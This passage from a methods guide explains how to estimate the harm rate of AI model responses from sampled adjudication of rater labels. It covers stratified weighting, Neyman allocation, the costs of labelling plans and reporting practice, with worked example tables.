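The agreed-safe responses add nearly twice as much error as the disputed ones, even though the adjudicator read more of them. Each agreed-safe response in the sample represents 8.6 responses, so finding a third harmful one would have raised the harm rate by 0.86 points, compared with 0.25 points for one more harmful disputed response. The combined standard error from both samples is 1.3 points.

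With only two harmful responses found, the standard error is a rough guide. An exact 95% interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the agreed-safe responses could add between 0.2 and 6.1 points to the overall harm rate. Even if a sample of 100 contained no harmful responses, the rate among agreed-safe responses could still be as high as about 3% by the "rule of three", which would add 2.6 points.

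Shared mistakes can be common. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the person who checked the automated grader agreed with only 63 of 80 unanimous labels, in a sample that was half breaches. The 40 agreed-harmful responses may contain mistakes too, but there are few enough to check them all, and each correction would lower the rate by only 0.1 points.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) shows the same pattern. It estimated how many reference answers in a set of database questions were defective. Experts reviewed all 73 questions that an earlier check had flagged, 40 of the 130 that had been examined but not flagged, and 40 of the 305 that had not been examined because nothing had prompted it. The 95% interval for the defect rate ran from 12.2% to 22.8%, and three-quarters of the variance came from the group of 305.

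Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, looked for faulty tasks in a benchmark where AI agents reproduce software vulnerabilities. A language model assessed all 1,507 tasks twice and gave the same label both times on 1,400. Experts settled the other 107, then did a blind review of a sample of the 1,400 and found two wrong labels. The published total of 338 faulty tasks includes those two corrections. Correcting only the errors found in a sample leaves similar errors in the unsampled tasks, so an evaluator who wants a rate has to scale up the sample's errors to cover all the tasks it was drawn from.

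### Weighting the groups

To combine the samples, the evaluator multiplies the harm rate in each group by that group's share of all responses and adds the results.

| Group | Responses | Adjudicated | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |
| Disputed | 100 | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Both raters say safe | 860 | 100 | 2 | 17.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 18 | 97.2 (9.7%) |

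Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) call this the stratified human mean in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. It is unbiased however unevenly the evaluator divides the reviews among the groups, as long as every group gets some and the items reviewed within each group are chosen at random. The table treats the 40 agreed-harmful labels as correct.

The adjudicator's labels give a harm rate for the disputed and agreed-safe responses together of 12.9% (18/140) without weights and 6.0% (57.2/960) with them. The unweighted rate is more than twice as high because disputes are 29% of the sample but only 10% of the 960 responses.

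Weighting can't correct for a review that takes the hardest or most alarming cases first. If the third rater picked the 40 worst-looking disputes and called 30 of them harmful, the evaluator would know that at least 70 of the 1,000 responses were harmful. The other 60 disputes had no chance of selection, so the 40 labels don't show how many of those are harmful, and the adjudicated rate could be anywhere from 7% to 13%.

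An evaluator can favour suspicious cases and still avoid this problem by giving every case some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The system is more likely to select items with many views or a high risk score, then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. A small minimum weight ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected.

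If the measured rate jumps, Pinterest sends experts the violations that most influence the estimate. Those reviews can remove false alarms but can't find missed violations. Dobi and colleagues accept this because false alarms dominate when violations are rare, but missed harms could matter just as much in a jailbreak evaluation with a success rate of 30%.

### Which groups should get more reviews

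Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) restates, allocates reviews to each group in proportion to the group's size times its standard deviation. For a harmful-or-safe label, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's harm rate. It is largest when half the group's responses are harmful and zero when all of them have the same true label.

Size times standard deviation is 100 × 0.49 = 49 for the disputes and 860 × 0.14 ≈ 120 for the agreed-safe responses. Under the rule, about 29% of the reviews therefore go to the disputes. For 140 reviews, this is almost exactly the split in the example.

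| Disputes reviewed | Agreed-safe responses reviewed | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 125 | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 100 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 40 | 1.9 points |

Settling every dispute before auditing anything else is the worst of these three plans. Dividing the reviews in proportion to group size (first row) does only slightly worse than Neyman's rule.

Neyman's rule depends on harm rates that the evaluator has to guess in advance. An evaluator who guesses that agreed-safe responses contain no harm will give them no reviews, and so won't find out if the guess is wrong. In tests on human preference and question-answering data, Liu and colleagues found that unequal allocation sometimes increased the error, because the automatic scores indicated high confidence for groups in which people's judgements varied. They recommend sampling in proportion to group size as a starting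 point.

A pilot round can replace the guess, but the results have been mixed. Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to adjust the allocation moderately, which reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight preference comparisons. For the question-answering systems, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

An evaluator can spend the whole budget on disagreements between two automated judges to find out which is more accurate, but estimating either judge's error rate also requires labelling cases where they agree. In an example from *AB/BA analysis* (2022), which concerns software that listens for a spoken keyword, Neyman's rule allocated 17% of the budget to the disagreements and reduced the number of labels needed by about 24% compared with random sampling.

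Difficult cases also take longer. In *VStress* (2026), reviewers spent an average of 2.18 minutes on items that automated checkers had accepted by a wide margin, and 3.07 minutes on items where the checkers had abstained. The usual adjustment divides each group's allocation by the square root of its average review time. With those times, the disputes' share of the reviews in the example would drop only from 29% to 26%.

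### A replay of budgeted review

Koomullil tested several review plans on the 651 grant descriptions that people had already labelled. He hid the labels, revealed a limited number under each plan, and compared the resulting estimate of total research funding with the total from all the labels. For the baseline plan, he used no predictions and chose descriptions in proportion to the grant amounts.

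The better plan had two phases. With a budget of 100 labels, it worked as follows:

1. Choose 25 texts in the same way as the baseline.
2. Use their labels to train a model that predicts, from the machine readings and other features, whether each remaining text describes research.
3. Choose 75 more texts, half by money alone and half by money multiplied by the model's uncertainty.
4. Estimate the total from the model's predictions, corrected by the weighted errors that the 75 labels reveal.

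The typical error (root mean square over 300 replays) was $1.36 billion, 42% lower than the baseline's $2.35 billion. At 200 labels, it was 51% lower. Part of the gain comes from using predictions in the estimate, and part from choosing more informative texts.

The gain depends on calibration, meaning that about 70% of the texts given a 70% chance of being research should be research. In another replay, Koomullil used probabilities from an uncorrected Dawid–Skene model, which put most texts close to 0% or 100%. Favouring uncertain texts then raised the error at 100 labels from $1.31 billion to $2.39 billion. The plan rarely chose texts that the model had misclassified with near certainty, and it gave a very large weight to each one it did choose. Choosing half of the texts by money alone brought the error down to $1.41 billion.

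The size of the gain also depends on whose labels count as correct. When the two-phase plan tuned its own model, the reduction at 100 labels was 42% if the adjudicated labels were treated as correct, but between 9% and 36% if one reader's labels or the majority's were used instead.

Koomullil also tried accepting the machine labels that looked safe to accept and reviewing only the rest. Under the looser of two acceptance rules, the accepted texts accounted for 98% of the money, and 2.6% of that money had the wrong label. The plan treated those labels as exact, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time. An evaluator who adjudicates disputes but assumes every agreed label is correct risks the same false precision.

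The 42% saving is in the number of labels, not in working time. The replay counted each label as one unit, although each had taken three readings and 152 had also needed a group discussion. Koomullil did not estimate the cost of this work. A plan that prioritises uncertain texts may select more of those that needed discussion, so its real advantage could be smaller.

### What the labels cost

When two raters disagree on 10% of responses, labelling every response three times takes 3,000 labels per 1,000 responses. Labelling each response twice and having a peer break ties takes 2,100 and gives the same final labels. Plans that use a trusted adjudicator on only a sample can require far fewer. The table assumes that the two raters flag harm equally often, that the adjudicator is always right, and that the harm rates are those in the example.

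| Procedure | Ordinary labels | Adjudicator labels | Times someone reads a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three peers label everything | 3,000 | 0 | 292 |
| Two raters, and a peer for every dispute | 2,100 | 0 | 234 |
| Two raters, and an adjudicator for 40 disputes and 100 agreed-safe responses | 2,000 | 140 | 212 |
| One rater, and an adjudicator's audit of 225 responses | 1,000 | 225 | 133 |
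| The adjudicator alone, on a random sample | 0 | 350 | 34 |

The last three plans estimate the harm rate with the same standard error, about 1.3 points. Using the adjudicator alone is cheapest if each of their labels costs less than about eight times as much as an ordinary label. One rater plus an audit is cheapest when the ratio is between about eight and twelve, and a second rater is worth paying for when it is above about twelve. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives a general formula for combining a cheap rater with an expensive one. The best share of items to give the expensive rater depends on the ratio of their costs and on how much the two raters' labels differ.

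The cheaper plans lose other information. Using one rater plus an audit leaves most responses with a single unchecked label and does not measure how often two ordinary raters would disagree.

The number of extra labels needed for tie-breaks varies with the type of harm. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three people were not unanimous on 43 of every 1,000 conversations when labelling harassment, and on 301 when labelling non-violent crime. With yes-or-no labels, two of the three raters picked at random would disagree on two-thirds of those conversations on average. Tie-breaks would therefore add about 29 labels per 1,000 conversations for harassment and 201 for non-violent crime (calculated).

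In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) cut costs by cancelling assignments when a model predicts that the worker will disagree with the majority. On images, this removed 35% of the repeated labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This would be risky for harm labels, because the predicted dissenter could be the only rater who recognises a working synthesis route.

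Collecting fewer labels also reduces how much harmful material people read. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Those who saw distressing content daily scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and they reported more secondary trauma. The survey can't establish that the content caused the distress, and moderators see images and videos, which people labelling a chatbot's text do not.

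Adjudicators may see a higher proportion of harmful responses than the original raters do. In the example, 40% of the disputed responses are harmful, compared with about 10% of all responses. Mixing in responses that the raters agreed were safe would lower that proportion, and would also stop the adjudicator from knowing which responses were disputed.

### What to publish

A reader can calculate every rate and bound from the counts A, S and D, the number of disputes adjudicated, and the number of those found harmful. Publishing the original labels is better still. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, archived both annotators' ratings and the final decisions for its 185 audited responses.

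Evaluators should also report how many labels changed in each direction. Timm and colleagues' review of 84 mismatches changed 16 labels from jailbroken to safe and two from safe to jailbroken. Reporting only the net decrease of 14 jailbroken labels would have hidden the two changes from safe to jailbroken.

If the main result is not a harm rate, the evaluator can recalculate it from each rater's original labels. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models that shared a pretraining run with models that shared only their training data. Two authors labelled 1,200 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels and settled their disagreements by discussion, still without seeing them. On the final labels, the correlation between models' weaknesses was 0.156 higher for models that shared a run. The two authors' original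 labels gave differences of 0.144 and 0.124, so the conclusion did not depend on the discussion, although the final labels gave the largest estimate.

The evaluator should fix the rule for disputes, the sample sizes and the point at which adjudication stops before seeing any rates. In the invented results below, model 1 looks safer on agreed responses and model 2 looks safer after adjudication, so an evaluator who chose the rule afterwards could decide which model looks safer. The audit widens the gap to 2.1 points, but the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the audit doesn't establish which model is safer. The standard errors cover only the sampling of responses for review.

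| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful (A) | 40 | 55 |
| Both raters say safe (S) | 860 | 905 |
| Disputed (D) | 100 | 40 |
| Disputes adjudicated | 40, at random | All 40 |
| Adjudicated disputes found harmful | 16 | 12 |
| Harmful share of disputes (q) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Agreed-only rate | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Adjudicated rate (standard error) | 8.0% (0.6) | 6.7% (0) |
| Lowest possible adjudicated rate | 4.0% | 5.5% |
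| Highest possible adjudicated rate | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Agreed-safe responses found harmful in audit | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Rate including the audit (standard error) | 9.7% (1.3) | 7.6% (0.8) |
| Who adjudicated | A chemist from outside the research team | The same chemist |
| What the adjudicator saw | The request and response, but not the earlier labels, model or condition | The same |
| Rule fixed before the results were known? | Yes, before labelling began | Yes, before labelling began |
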